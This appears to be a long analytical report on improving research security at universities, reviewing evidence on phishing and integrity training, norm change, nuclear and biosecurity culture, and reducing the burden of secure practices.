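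Interactive lessons have a slightly better record. In San Diego, people who finished one were 19% less likely to fall for later emails than people who started one but gave up. Conscientious people may be more likely to finish, and Ho and colleagues accept that this could explain the whole difference. They also see some evidence that the lesson itself helped, because people who finished an ordinary page of advice showed no such improvement. But the interactive lesson took more conscientiousness to finish, since people had to answer every question rather than just scroll to a button.

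NSF's course is more like a compulsory annual course than a fake phishing email. The health system in San Diego also required an annual course, which covered phishing at length. Ho and colleagues found that employees who had finished it within the past month fell for about as many fake emails as those whose training was more than a year out of date. This comparison couldn't detect a benefit that never faded, because nearly everyone had taken the course at some point, but such a lasting benefit seems unlikely.

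### Why test scores improve more than behaviour

*Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined the results of 69 studies. It measured the effect of training as *d*, the difference that training makes divided by the typical spread between people. For knowledge, attitudes and other precursors of behaviour, *d* was 1.02, which means that the average trained person would score higher than about 85% of untrained people if scores follow a bell curve. For behaviour, *d* was only 0.36 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.80), which lowers that figure to about 64%.

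The researchers describe this as "a clear inability of current training approaches to change behaviour". That goes too far, because the interval includes both a large benefit and none. But some of the studies measured behaviour by asking people what they do, as Prümmer explains in *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs* on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, and their answers probably make the training look more effective than it is. The team found no delivery method that was clearly better than the others.

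Prümmer told Cybersecurity Dive that the field has become "extremely good at changing these precursors to behaviour" but not the behaviour itself.

Recognizing a scam is easier in a quiz than in an inbox. The quiz usually comes soon after the lesson and covers the same material, and people taking it know that some of the emails are fake. A real scam might arrive among 60 genuine messages on a busy afternoon, and someone whose quiz score has risen from 5 to 9 out of 10 may never ask whether it is suspicious. Volunteers in laboratory studies also put more effort into their training. Ho and colleagues cite one experiment in which people spent 15 minutes on it. They also cite other work in which quiz scores fell back to their starting level within four or five months.

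The knowledge may not be very useful either. Phishing lessons tend to list clues, such as odd web addresses and spelling mistakes, but attackers can now use AI to avoid the mistakes. In *Phish Out of Water*, Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested 26 clues of five types on more than 50,000 Walmart employees. According to their preliminary survey results, the type of clue made no difference to how people behaved. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, people who had just clicked on one email were most likely to click again when the next used the same kinds of persuasion, even though they had seen a lesson about the first one.

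Even a perfect lesson would also leave unchanged the weak incentives that the Alan Turing Institute's team found.

Research security differs from phishing in a way that favours training. People decide whether to click in a second or two, dozens of times a day, and most already know that scam emails exist. A researcher offered a visiting professorship has days or weeks to think about it, and may not know that an unpaid title counts as an outside appointment. Such decisions are rare, so the researcher will probably have forgotten the details of any course, but there is time to look them up if the researcher remembers that there is something to ask and whom to ask. The phishing trials are therefore good evidence against relying on training to keep people alert, but weaker evidence against using it to teach them a rule.

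### Research integrity courses

Courses in research integrity are a closer comparison, because they reach the same people and deal with some of the same slow decisions, such as what to disclose. In 2016 Ana Marušić and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Interventions to Prevent Misconduct and Promote Integrity in Research and Publication* for Cochrane, an organisation known for strict assessments of medical evidence. They found 31 studies with 9,571 participants. Fifteen were randomised trials, and most of those had serious weaknesses.

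Integrity training had some good effects on attitudes, but its effects on knowledge were minimal or didn't last, a worse result than cybersecurity training usually produces. The reviewers rated the evidence on conduct as very low in quality and were uncertain whether training reduces misconduct. They found no studies that measured results for a whole organisation.

Plagiarism was a partial exception. The reviewers thought that training might reduce it, especially with practical exercises and software that compares a student's text with other sources. For *Rational Ignorance in Education* (2012), Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob gave students in randomly chosen courses at a selective American college a short online tutorial before they submitted their papers. Across more than 1,200 papers, the tutorial cut plagiarism by about two percentage points, which was most of it. A follow-up survey suggested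 that the tutorial worked by teaching students what plagiarism is, rather than by making them more afraid of getting caught.

Later reviews are more encouraging about courses but add little evidence about conduct. *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* (Watts et al., 2017) combined 66 studies of ethics teaching in the sciences and found that it generally helps, based mainly on tests and responses to written cases. *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training* (Katsarov et al., 2022) used 30 studies to compare teaching methods. Discussing standards and applying them in practice improved knowledge considerably. The most effective courses overall got people emotionally involved in deciding how to handle a problem, while abstract debate about ethical questions was much less effective.

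Conduct is hard to study because misconduct is rare and people hide it. Suppose 2% of researchers would conceal an outside post and a course cuts this to 1%, which would be a very good result. A trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, even if the investigators could discover every concealed post. No university is large enough to run such a trial easily by itself. The lack of evidence that integrity courses improve conduct is therefore a poor reason to conclude that they don't.

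The Cochrane review also found that when journals changed the form on which authors state who contributed what, the truthfulness of the answers changed. Changing a form is cheaper than running a course, and universities could apply this directly to the January declaration that asks about outside "employment". Adding the words "including unpaid and honorary posts" would take a minute, and everyone would see them when they had to answer.

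### Forty people and one email

In a typical month at San Diego, about 10% of staff fell for the fake email. To see what a small benefit from training means for a whole research group, suppose an attacker emails all 40 members of the group. Assume that each member has the same 10% chance of falling for the email, independently of the others, and that training cuts this chance by 1.7 points to 8.3%.

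Without training, the chance that nobody falls for the email is 0.9 to the power of 40, or 1.5%, so the chance that at least one person does is 98.5%. With training, the chance that nobody falls for it is 0.917 to the power of 40, or 3.1%, so the chance that at least one person does is still 96.9%.

Training reduces the expected number of victims from 4 to 3.3. This is useful if each victim adds to the damage, as when criminals try to divert people's salaries. But the attackers who closed Europe's supercomputers in 2020 could get into a system with a single login. To stop such an attacker even half the time, the group would have to reduce each member's chance of being fooled to about 1.7%. Even the least successful email in the San Diego trial fooled 1.8% of people, and at that rate it would fool at least one member of the group slightly more than half the time.

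The members wouldn't really decide independently. They do similar work, so the same email may look plausible to all of them or to none, and the first to spot the attack may warn the rest. This makes it more likely that nobody falls for a given email, so both percentages are probably too high. But the attacker can try again with a different email.

The group can do better by warning people before they click or by making stolen passwords harder to use. The table is based on the assumption that everyone who falls for the email hands over a password. The third row uses a result from the 2021 trial, in which a short warning at the top of the fake emails cut dangerous actions by two-thirds. In the last two rows, a stronger login is assumed to make 99% of stolen passwords useless.

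| Defence | Chance that each person gives the attacker a way in | Chance that at least one of the 40 does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 98.5% |
| Training | 8.3% | 96.9% |
| Warnings on suspicious emails | 3.3% | 74% |
| Stronger login | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| Stronger login and training | 0.083% | 3.3% |

The figure for warnings overstates how well they would work in practice, because the company in the trial knew which emails were fake and could put a warning on every one. A real filter would miss some fake emails and flag genuine ones until people stopped noticing the warnings. Longer warnings that listed the reasons for suspicion worked no better than short ones.

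The 99 in 100 is only an illustration, but some kinds of login resist phishing well. A code from a phone, which the group already uses, stops a thief who has only the password, but not a fake website that also asks for the code and passes it to the real site within seconds. A hardware security key checks the site's address and won't respond to a fake one, so a deceived user has no code to give away. Ho and colleagues recommend these keys, along with password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site, though they acknowledge that both can be awkward to use. The group could start with its three engineers, because their administrator accounts would be the most useful to an intruder.

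Limiting how many logins can reach anything valuable also helps. If only the five group members who work on the hospital's data can reach it, the chance that a phishing email to the whole group exposes it falls from 98.5% to 41%, without training or new equipment. Moving the data off the shared cluster has already reduced the risk more than the best phishing course in these trials could.

### What training is good for

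Training is a sensible way to tell people what the rules are, whom to ask about a doubtful case, and how someone might approach them to obtain sensitive research. An approach might begin with a flattering email about a doctoral student's first paper, followed by a paid invitation to speak and, a few months later, a friendly request for the code behind the next paper. None of these steps is alarming, and most such invitations are genuine, so a student who has never heard the pattern described has no reason to mention it to anyone.

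A newcomer to the group of 40 needs to know which items are on the protected list, that nobody shares logins, and the name of the person to ask. An engineer can explain this in ten minutes while setting up the newcomer's account. The 14 people who handle protected items need perhaps 20 more minutes on the specific item they are about to use. A postdoc who works only on public data would gain nothing from that extra training.

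The timing of training matters because people forget it. The CITI Program's *Research Security Resources You Should Know* describes a checklist for international travel and a sample briefing for people about to leave, both produced by the SECURE Center. They cover cybersecurity, export controls and personal safety. A researcher who is told the day before a flight that clean laptops are available can go and borrow one. The same advice in an annual course will reach most people when they have no trip planned. Lain and colleagues make a similar suggestion for phishing in their 2024 study. They would move the teaching into separate sessions and replace surprise tests with announced drills, in which emails are labelled as tests and ask people to practise reporting them.

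Some universities are moving towards individual conversations. Tam Dao told the National Academies' workshop that Rice University in Texas is replacing generic training with one-to-one meetings, where the research security team and an academic write a plan for protecting the technology in that person's project. Dao presented no figures on whether this changes behaviour, and it is expensive. Rice has a team of five for about 300 faculty, and at the same ratio a university with 3,000 academics would need a team of 50. A large university would have to reserve such meetings for people whose work is on a protected list and find something cheaper for everyone else.

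Discussing a case is one cheaper option, and the reviews of integrity training give it some support. Stalker-Lehoux said that when NSF showed its own staff a proposal and the plan for reducing its risks, a lot of conversation followed. She advised against presenting cases in a "scary, geopolitical context" in which everyone who collaborates will get into trouble. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell suggested telling researchers about real losses to China and what happened to the research afterwards. These suggestions conflict somewhat, but a group could discuss both a theft and a partnership that went ahead after someone asked a good question and changed the terms.

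Deanna Caputo of the research organisation MITRE, who was on the workshop's planning committee, warned that faculty may not want training at all. She proposed talking about education, awareness and behaviour change instead. Caputo has reason to be wary of the usual training, because she led an early randomised trial of embedded phishing training that found no significant effect. Changing the name probably won't win over many academics if the sessions are still an hour of slides.

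The group of 40 could spend half an hour of its Tuesday meeting on a case twice a year, which would take 40 hours of people's time. Adding ten minutes for each of about 24 newcomers a year, and the extra 20 minutes for each of the 14 people with protected items, would bring the total to about 49 hours. Sending all 40 members through the one-hour course would take 40. No trial has compared the two approaches, but the meetings have the advantage that people can ask questions about their own work and the group leader hears them.

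For the group's first case, the leader might describe a foreign institute that offers to pay for a visiting student, and ask what people would do next. Someone will say they would check who funds the institute, and the leader can then ask them to try it on a laptop. If nobody finds the answer within ten minutes, they will have learned that they need the research office's help.

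## Changing norms through group leaders, peers and rewards

When a group leader looks up a partner's funder during a meeting, the students see how to do the check and that somebody senior thinks it is worth ten minutes of everyone's time. A course can teach the method, but people learn what their group cares about mostly by watching each other.

### How a norm spreads

Doctoral students have good reasons to copy their group leader, who writes their references, decides authorship on papers, and has succeeded in the career they want. The National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025) records a talk by Peter Fisher of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about a 2019 JASON study of research security. The study identified group leaders as key because they set their groups' norms and recruit and train the members. JASON also tried to list the norms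 that govern research, but found this difficult because fields differ in their history and in their views on sharing data. It settled for questions that researchers can ask about any proposed collaboration, such as whether the terms are in writing and whether any part of it seems unusual or unnecessary.

People also infer approval from silence. Suppose a postdoc says at lunch that she has sent the group's unreleased data to a friend at another university, and the group leader, who is thinking about a grant deadline, says nothing. The five students at the table may reasonably conclude that the group accepts this kind of sharing, and the leader won't realise he has taught them that.

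Small differences between groups can have large effects. In 1978, the American sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why with a model in which each person adopts a behaviour after seeing a certain number of others do so. Suppose ten people use the shared microscope, all under one postdoc's account. One will switch to her own account whatever the others do, another will switch after seeing one person do it, another after seeing two, and so on up to nine. All ten end up switching. But if the person who needed one example had needed two, only the first person would switch, because a single example wouldn't be enough for anyone else. If the group leader then started using his own account as well, there would be two examples, and the other nine would soon follow.

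Those two groups of ten have almost identical attitudes, so asking people what they think of shared logins would barely tell the groups apart. The model also counts only behaviour that people can see. This makes it harder to apply to security, because everyone can see a dataset that a colleague has published but hardly anyone sees a colleague decide against sending one.

Telling people how often others break a rule can lead more of them to break it. Robert Cialdini and colleagues put up signs in the Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where visitors were stealing fossil wood, and left marked pieces along the paths. Visitors took about 8% of the pieces when the sign said that many past visitors had removed wood, and under 2% when it simply asked them not to remove any. A security officer who announces that most groups never check their partners risks persuading the groups that do check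 to stop.

Rewards also shape what people believe their institution values. If a lecturer is promoted for papers written with a partner nobody checked, while a colleague who spent a term sorting out a doubtful agreement is told to publish more, everyone in the department will conclude that publishing matters more than research security.

### Evidence that norms predict conduct

The best evidence comes from surveys about research integrity. *What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research have...* (2007) analyses answers from 1,479 early-career and 1,768 mid-career American scientists funded by the NIH, whom Melissa Anderson and colleagues surveyed in 2002. Early-career researchers had lower odds of problematic behaviour if a mentor had guided them on ethics or on research itself, and higher odds if the mentoring had concerned money and professional survival. A group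 leader who teaches students how to get ahead may therefore pass on a norm that contradicts the university's ethics course.

Formal training had mixed results. Among early-career researchers, it was associated with more problems in handling data, while mid-career researchers who had taken courses and also encountered ethics in their other training had fewer problems of some kinds, such as cutting corners. Lab Online's *Lecturing on ethics leads to misconduct* (2007) covered the study, but its headline presents a correlation as a cause. People who have taken an ethics course may just be better at recognising their own lapses.

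*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger Dutch survey, which included norms directly and drew answers from 6,813 researchers in all fields. The questions about fabricating or falsifying results used a technique that adds chance to each reply, so that no single answer exposes anyone. An estimated 8.3% had done one or the other in the previous three years, and 51.3% frequently engaged in at least one of 11 lesser practices, such as keeping inadequate notes.

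Researchers who subscribed more strongly to scientific norms behaved slightly better. One standard deviation more commitment (roughly the gap between an average researcher and one in the top sixth) went with 12% lower odds of a frequent lapse, which would reduce the share of researchers with such a lapse from 51% to about 48%. A similar increase in how well people thought their colleagues behaved would reduce it to 49%. The same increase in publication pressure would raise it to 56%, so an institution that strengthens norms while adding pressure to publish could easily end up worse off.

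Outright misconduct was less common among people who expected reviewers to notice it. An increase of one standard deviation in that expectation corresponded to a fall in misconduct from 8.3% to about 5.4%. Expecting collaborators to notice made no clear difference. Responsible mentoring was only weakly associated with the less serious practices, which weakens the case for mentors based on Anderson's survey. Research security has few equivalents of a journal reviewer. The closest is probably an adviser who reads an agreement before anyone signs it.

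Respondents rated their own commitment to scientific norms at 6.1 out of 7 and their colleagues' adherence at 4.2. Some of this gap must be self-flattery, and the ratings compare people's own beliefs with the behavior they see in others. But the pattern resembles a group in which everyone privately approves of separate logins and thinks the others find them fussy. The leader of such a group can make some difference just by asking members, in front of one another, what they think.

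Research on company employees has found similar results. A meta-analysis by Alec Cram and colleagues (2019) combined 95 empirical papers on why people obey information security policies and sorted 401 variables into 17 categories. Attitudes, personal ethics and beliefs about what others expect were among the better predictors of compliance, ahead of punishments and rewards.

All of these results are correlations, and in several the cause and effect could be reversed. A researcher who has cut corners may decide afterwards that the norm was never important, and a student who is already in trouble has more reason to ask a mentor about survival. Many of the studies of employees measure attitudes and intentions in the same questionnaire, and people like to appear consistent in their answers. The Dutch response rate was about 21% at the institutions where the team could calculate it. Researchers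 can't infer from such data how much conduct would improve if a university strengthened a norm; they would have to change a norm and measure the effect.

### Nosek's five steps

The open science movement has tried to change norms more deliberately than anyone else in academia. The American psychologist Brian Nosek co-founded the Center for Open Science, which encourages researchers to publish their data and to register their plans before a study begins. In slides from a talk to university research administrators, Nosek (2018) lists five steps for changing a research culture: make the behaviour possible, then easy, normative, rewarding and finally required. The Center for Open Science's *Strategy for culture change* explains that each step depends on the ones before it. Motivating and training individuals is often not enough, and can make things worse, because people who know what they ought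 to do feel powerless in a culture that doesn't value it.

The table applies the steps to the two-person check on a foreign partner's funding.

| Step | For open data | For the check on a partner's funding |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | A public repository will store the data | Somebody at the university can trace a funder |
| Easy | Researchers can upload from software they already use | The adviser usually answers within two days |
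| Normative | A badge on the paper shows that the authors shared their data | The leader asks about funders at ordinary meetings |
| Rewarding | Journals accept some studies before the results are in | Promotion panels make allowance for delays the check causes |
| Required | The journal won't publish without the data | Nothing on the protected list leaves the group before the check |

Governments have tended to start at the bottom of this table. Researchers who have to certify that they've completed training, but can't find anyone to trace a funder, will come to think that security only means getting certificates.

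The Center for Open Science notes that researchers almost universally endorse transparency already, so its campaign only has to help them act on it. Security lacks that advantage. Nosek's slides list secrecy among the "counternorms" of science, so a security campaign that asks for secrecy in general will conflict with the values that made the open data campaign possible. At the National Academies event, John Sarrao of the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California suggested a better starting point, which is to tell researchers that the aim is to protect their work and make sure they get the credit for it. He called this a powerful lever. Most researchers already guard against being scooped, and those with patient data already accept a duty to the patients.

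Researchers seem to want the early steps most. The UK Reproducibility Network's *Open Research Programme Survey 2025 Report* (2026) covered 1,408 people at 19 British institutions. When asked what would help them adopt more open practices, they ranked guidance, infrastructure and time above recognition in hiring and promotion. Only 18% engaged with open research when hiring or promoting staff, despite years of campaigning for reform. However, people may underestimate how much career rewards influence them, and those who answer a survey about open research are probably keener on it than most.

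The same survey gives some reason to doubt that requirements should come last. Open access publishing, which British funders require, was the most widely used practice at 86%, compared with 25% for registering a study in advance. But repositories and library staff had supported open access for two decades by the time the requirements became strict.

### Open data badges

In January 2014 the journal *Psychological Science* began printing a small badge on papers whose authors had put their data in a public repository. The badge was meant to reward sharing and also to make it a norm, by showing every reader that colleagues share their data and that the journal approves. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues, 2016) reports that the share of the journal's papers reporting open data rose from 2.5% before the badges to 22.8% afterwards, and to 39.4% in the first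 half of 2015. In four comparison journals it stayed below 5%.

The badge also improved the quality of the data people shared, probably because authors had to meet specific criteria. Of 46 papers with a data badge, 38 had complete data, compared with only 7 of 18 papers in the same journal that claimed open data on a website or in a repository but had no badge.

No one assigned the badges to journals at random. The editor changed other policies that year, and authors who already liked sharing may have started sending their papers to *Psychological Science*. Several of the researchers, including Nosek, worked for the organisation that promotes the badges. A 2025 review, *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, lists nine studies of badges, most of which also compare journals with and without them. It lists only one study of role models, which suggests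 that few researchers have tested the usual advice about group leaders.

*Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* (Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett, 2020) reports a randomised trial at a medical journal. Some authors received an email offering a badge if they shared their data, while others received an email about data sharing without the offer. Two of 57 papers in the badge group shared their data openly, compared with 2 of 54 in the control group. The researchers recruited far fewer than the 171 papers they wanted in each group, so the odds ratio of 0.9 has a wide confidence interval, from 0.1 to 9.0. The trial suggests that an effect as large as the one in psychology is unlikely in medicine, but it can't rule out a smaller, useful one.

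The trial also tested the effect of a reward rather than a norm, since a private email offering one author a reward can't change what that author sees other people in the field doing. To test the badge as a norm, researchers would have to randomise whole journals and wait several years. Medical authors also face limits on sharing patient data, which a badge doesn't remove.

The long-term record suggests that some fields respond more slowly than others. Neve and Rousselet (2025), in *The Evolution of Data Sharing Practices in the Psychological Literature*, followed the journals to the end of 2019. The share of papers with a data sharing statement approached 100% in *Psychological Science* and in *Cognition*, which had made sharing compulsory. In *Clinical Psychological Science*, which adopted badges in 2016, the share began to rise only two years later. A vice-president who judged that journal's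 scheme after 18 months might have cancelled it before the rise began.

In both of the successful journals, however, only about half of the datasets were reusable, and this share did not improve with time. Temple University's *Evaluating the Success of Open Data Badges* describes how Bradley Baker and colleagues found that a worrying proportion of badged studies could not be reproduced. Authors had met the badge's requirements, which did not include checking whether somebody else could repeat the analysis. Rewards for security could go wrong in the same way if a panel merely counts completed partnership checks.

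The journal's next move followed Nosek's sequence. According to its publisher, the Association for Psychological Science (APS), the share of articles earning at least one badge rose from 20% in 2014 to 83% in 2021. The journal made plans to require some open practices only after this rise. It still only encouraged data sharing while it collected authors' reasons for refusing, so that an eventual rule would have sensible exemptions.

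Universities can make research security practices visible internally, for example by having a respected professor describe to a department meeting how a funding check changed a contract. They can't copy the public badge, because it would show thieves which groups have something worth protecting.

### Nuclear security culture

People who want a model for universities often point to nuclear science, whose researchers Ashdown considers alert to misuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international guidance for the field, has been trying to build a security culture for two decades. The IAEA's *Enhancing Nuclear Security Culture in Organizations* defines security culture as the characteristics, attitudes and behaviour of individuals and institutions that help to support and sustain nuclear security. In practice, the IAEA wants staff to be vigilant and question irregularities.

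The IAEA's 2008 model breaks nuclear security culture down into 30 characteristics, including vigilance, with 120 indicators (Kader Ibrahim and Naz, 2024, *Cultivating Vigilance Culture*). In 2017 the agency published a method for facilities to assess themselves, *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities*. Operators have obvious reasons to keep the findings confidential, so outsiders can study the model in detail but have very little evidence of whether facilities that use it become more secure.

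The failures are better documented. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects cases from nuclear sites and other heavily guarded places. Insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Bunn and Sagan suspect insiders in the remaining cases too, because nobody noticed that the material was missing. In another case, an insider set off explosives on top of a reactor's pressure vessel. The guide's advice is mostly a list of assumptions to avoid, such as that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations, or that staff follow the security rules.

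In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reached the outer wall of the building where the United States stores its highly enriched uranium. The Energy Department's inspector general found that some cameras had been out of order for months and that guards had grown used to false alarms. People inside heard the activists hammering on the wall and assumed it was maintenance. Everyone at Y-12 would have agreed that intruders were a serious matter, but the descriptive norm had become to treat an alarm as a nuisance.

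Bunn and Sagan also note that the nuclear industry routinely shares safety incidents through international bodies, while nuclear security had no comparable system when they wrote. Managers who never hear about thefts at other sites can easily believe that their own site is safe. Universities also publish few incidents, and would probably gain more from sharing cases than from a list of 120 indicators.

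The comparison with nuclear science has limits. A nuclear site can weigh its uranium to check whether any is missing, but copying a dataset leaves the original in place. Unlike a nuclear site, a research group may also plan to release what it holds. Still, nuclear science suggests that belief in a threat isn't enough to keep people careful, so a plan that relies mainly on convincing academics that the threat is real may not work.

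### Biosecurity in the life sciences

Biologists are a closer comparison, because they work in ordinary universities and publish most of their research. In the mid-2000s, Malcolm Dando and Brian Rappert ran seminars in British university departments about dual-use research. They found little sign that participants saw biological weapons as a substantial threat or thought that research like theirs might contribute to it.

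More encouragingly, about 15% of the life scientists who answered a 2009 survey by the US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science had changed something in their work because of dual-use concerns, although no rule required it. Some had dropped a project or avoided a collaboration. Most of those invited didn't reply, so the share among all life scientists may be lower. Some of these decisions may have hindered science without making anyone safer.

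The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at a US Army laboratory, had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove he was responsible. Ivins had written to a colleague about his paranoid and delusional thoughts, yet he kept his access to anthrax for years. The case prompted proposals for a national vetting programme like the one for people who handle nuclear weapons. In 2009 the government's biosecurity advisory board advised against it, because there was too little evidence that such vetting works to justify the burden on laboratories. It preferred to strengthen what it called a culture of responsibility.

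The evidence for that alternative was hardly better. *The Culture of Biosafety, Biosecurity, and Responsible Conduct in the Life Sciences* (2019), a literature review by Dana Perkins and colleagues, contains far more about what such a culture should include than about whether trying to create one has changed what people do in the lab. University managers who adopt "security culture" from biology or nuclear science are therefore borrowing a sensible idea that has been little tested in either field.

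### What a vice-president for research can do

A vice-president for research, called a pro-vice-chancellor in many British universities, usually begins with a message. A good example is *Why research security matters more than ever*, a post to colleagues by Nalin Thakkar (2026), a senior leader at the University of Manchester. He recalls the anxiety about the EU's Clinical Trials Directive 25 years ago and writes that its rules became part of being a responsible researcher. He directs colleagues to a hub with guidance and expert staff, and assures them that the aim is "empowering you, not policing you".

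The comparison is apt, but it also supports the sceptics, because rules can become normal and still be badly designed. In 2012 the European Commission reported that applications to run clinical trials in the EU had fallen by 25% in four years. Many researchers blamed the Clinical Trials Directive, which the Commission proposed to replace.

The post offers support, which covers the early steps on Nosek's list, but does not mention promotion. The most common failure of this kind is probably a message from leaders with no change in promotion criteria. Academics have read many such messages about teaching, outreach and open data, and have learned to look at who gets promoted.

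Changing the criteria is hard because people will do needless checks if panels reward the number of checks, or turn down harmless partners if panels reward refusals. It is safer to remove the penalty for being careful. Panels could let candidates explain that a security review delayed a paper or grant, and could count time spent advising colleagues on partnerships as service, as they do with peer review.

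Timing can also reduce the penalty. The Center for Open Science looks for decision points where a small change has a large effect. One such change is getting journals to judge a study before its results exist. A university could likewise review a project's risks while the group is writing the grant application, when a two-month delay would not make anyone lose the claim to be first.

The vice-president also has to decide who will talk to researchers about security. If the university hires a mid-level officer who has never run a research project, professors will forward the officer's emails to a junior colleague. An officer with the right expertise also needs backing from someone professors respect, for instance a scientist who spends a day a week on the role and can ring another professor to say that a contract looks wrong.

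The Texas A&M University System gave its reviews of foreign agreements authority by putting senior people in charge. Joe Elabd, its vice chancellor for research, told the National Academies event that in 2021 the system examined nearly 100 agreements with countries of concern and ended most of them. Many were exchange programmes that involved no money, and the people who signed them hadn't realised there was any risk. Elabd and the general counsel now help review about 20 proposed foreign engagements a week. At 15 minutes each, the reviews take five hours of their week. Their involvement shows that the leadership is serious, but it also moves the check to a distant office, and group leaders may stop thinking about the risks of a partnership because they expect Elabd to do so.

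People also notice what the vice-president does. A vice-president who signs an agreement with a foreign university during a visit, before anyone has asked who funds its laboratories, will undo a year of messages about research security.

It makes sense to start with a few groups that have something worth protecting and leaders whom other academics respect. If five of these groups adopt the funding check and one leader says at a faculty meeting that it saved her from a bad contract, the next ten will be easier to persuade. Once the number of groups using the check has doubled, the vice-president can announce it, which is more useful than complaining about the groups that haven't adopted it.

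### What a group leader can do

A group leader has less power than a vice-president but far more contact with the people who handle the data. The leader of the group of 40 might start with one habit, such as asking who pays for a partner's laboratory, and apply it to his own collaborations first. If he admits that he has worked with somebody for six years without knowing the answer, students will find it easier to admit the same.

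A group leader also needs to respond when he notices a security shortcut, preferably that day and calmly. If a visitor is using a postdoc's login, it is enough to say, "Let's get her her own account." If getting the account takes a month, the leader should raise the delay with the IT department.

Group leaders travel, and newcomers learn most from the people who sit near them. In a group that takes in about 24 people a year, a habit that only the leader practises won't last long. The leader could ask two postdocs, chosen because others already go to them for help, to raise the question when he is away. If he gives the job to the newest student, as often happens with safety duties, everybody will conclude that it matters little.

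A group leader also controls some rewards. If a student loses six weeks because a partner's funding needs checking, the leader can extend a deadline, find money for a later conference, or explain the delay in a reference. But telling the group even once that the university is making them do these checks can undo all of this.

After a few months, when the leader returns from a trip, he can ask which new partners came up while he was away and what people found out about them.

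## Making the secure way of working the easy one

A group leader can ask for careful habits, but other people in the university usually decide how much work those habits take. Two studies of office workers help predict what people do when that work is too much.

### A limited budget of effort

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the burden of complying against what it would achieve. The researchers compared employees' patience to a budget. People accept a certain amount of security effort for their employer's sake, and once they reach that limit, they start skipping security steps.

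In the slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse adds that the load builds up across tasks, and that how burdensome a task feels matters more than how long it takes.

A doctoral student might spend Monday to Wednesday entering login codes from her phone, correcting a form about a visitor and waiting for permission to install a plotting program. On Thursday, a foreign collaborator asks for some unpublished data. Finding out who funds him would take ten minutes and would probably be the most useful security task of her week, but she doesn't bother. The research office may conclude that she doesn't care about funders, when the IT department's demands have already used up her patience.

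Seventeen interviews can suggest that such a budget exists, but nobody can say how many minutes it contains. It is probably larger for people who believe the risk is real. The idea still gives universities a reason to look for an old rule to drop before they add a new one.

### Private workarounds

Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company. Of these, 108 said they took active measures to protect its information, yet many also broke its security policy. "Shadow security" is the researchers' term for the measures that security-conscious employees devise when they think they can't follow the official ones. One man moved files on an unencrypted memory stick, then deleted them from it. He knew this "isn't perfect", but it was quicker than following the policy.

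The table pairs some of the company's workarounds with likely equivalents in a research group.

| Workaround in the company | Employees who mentioned it | Equivalent in a research group | What would make it unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping local copies because the connection was slow | 12 | A student keeps scans on a laptop | Fast storage beside the processors |
| Using a colleague's login while waiting for access | 13 | A visitor works under a postdoc's name | An account that is ready on the first day |
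| Writing down rarely used passwords | 37 | A list taped inside a lab notebook | A password manager |
| Getting round a block, for example by renaming a file | 43 | A postdoc sends code through a private email account | An approved way to share files with partners |

These numbers are probably too low, because the interviewers did not press anyone to admit to workarounds. The employees were also volunteers from a single company, so the numbers can't show how common each workaround is elsewhere.

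A security measure that a researcher improvises protects only against the dangers the researcher thought of. The student with the scans may encrypt her laptop, delete the patients' dates of birth, and believe that the hospital would approve. But the laptop may copy everything to her personal cloud account each night.

*Investigating Shadow IT Use and Adoption in Educational Institutions* (Kelso, Soneji and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 375 American school and university teachers who had used tools their institutions hadn't provided. Of these, 231 stored student data on personal devices, and 127 had personal cloud backups of those devices. Only 33 of the 107 teachers who had received a formal warning changed what they did. In a second survey, 7 of 21 system administrators had recommended unapproved tools. The first survey excluded teachers who had never used such tools and concerned teaching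 rather than research, so it can't show how many researchers do the same.

Kirlappos and colleagues advise companies to treat each workaround as a sign of where the official method fails. A university could start by asking research groups which steps they avoid and what they do instead.

### What ten minutes a day costs

A login step that took each member of a group of 40 ten minutes a day would take the group about 1,470 hours a year, compared with 40 hours for a one-hour course. Academics are more likely to complain about the course because it takes up a visible hour in their calendars, but shortening the login step by two minutes a day would save the group 293 hours a year, more than seven times the total time they would spend on the course.

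A well-run login takes far less than ten minutes. *DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) examines a system at the University of California, Irvine, in which users type a password and then approve the login on their phones. The approval took 7.82 seconds on average, excluding the slowest 5%. At that speed, a user would have to approve 77 logins a day to spend ten minutes on approvals.

*Empirical Measurement of Systemic 2FA Usability* (Reynolds, Samarin and colleagues, 2020) examined more than 37 million login records from two other American universities and estimated that the second step took the average user 23 minutes a year at one and 16 at the other. For 40 people that is 10 to 15 hours, much less time than the course. Many of those users logged in rarely, so researchers who use a cluster all day would spend more. Even at ten approvals a day, the group would lose about 190 hours a year,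 so requiring a phone code from everyone was reasonable.

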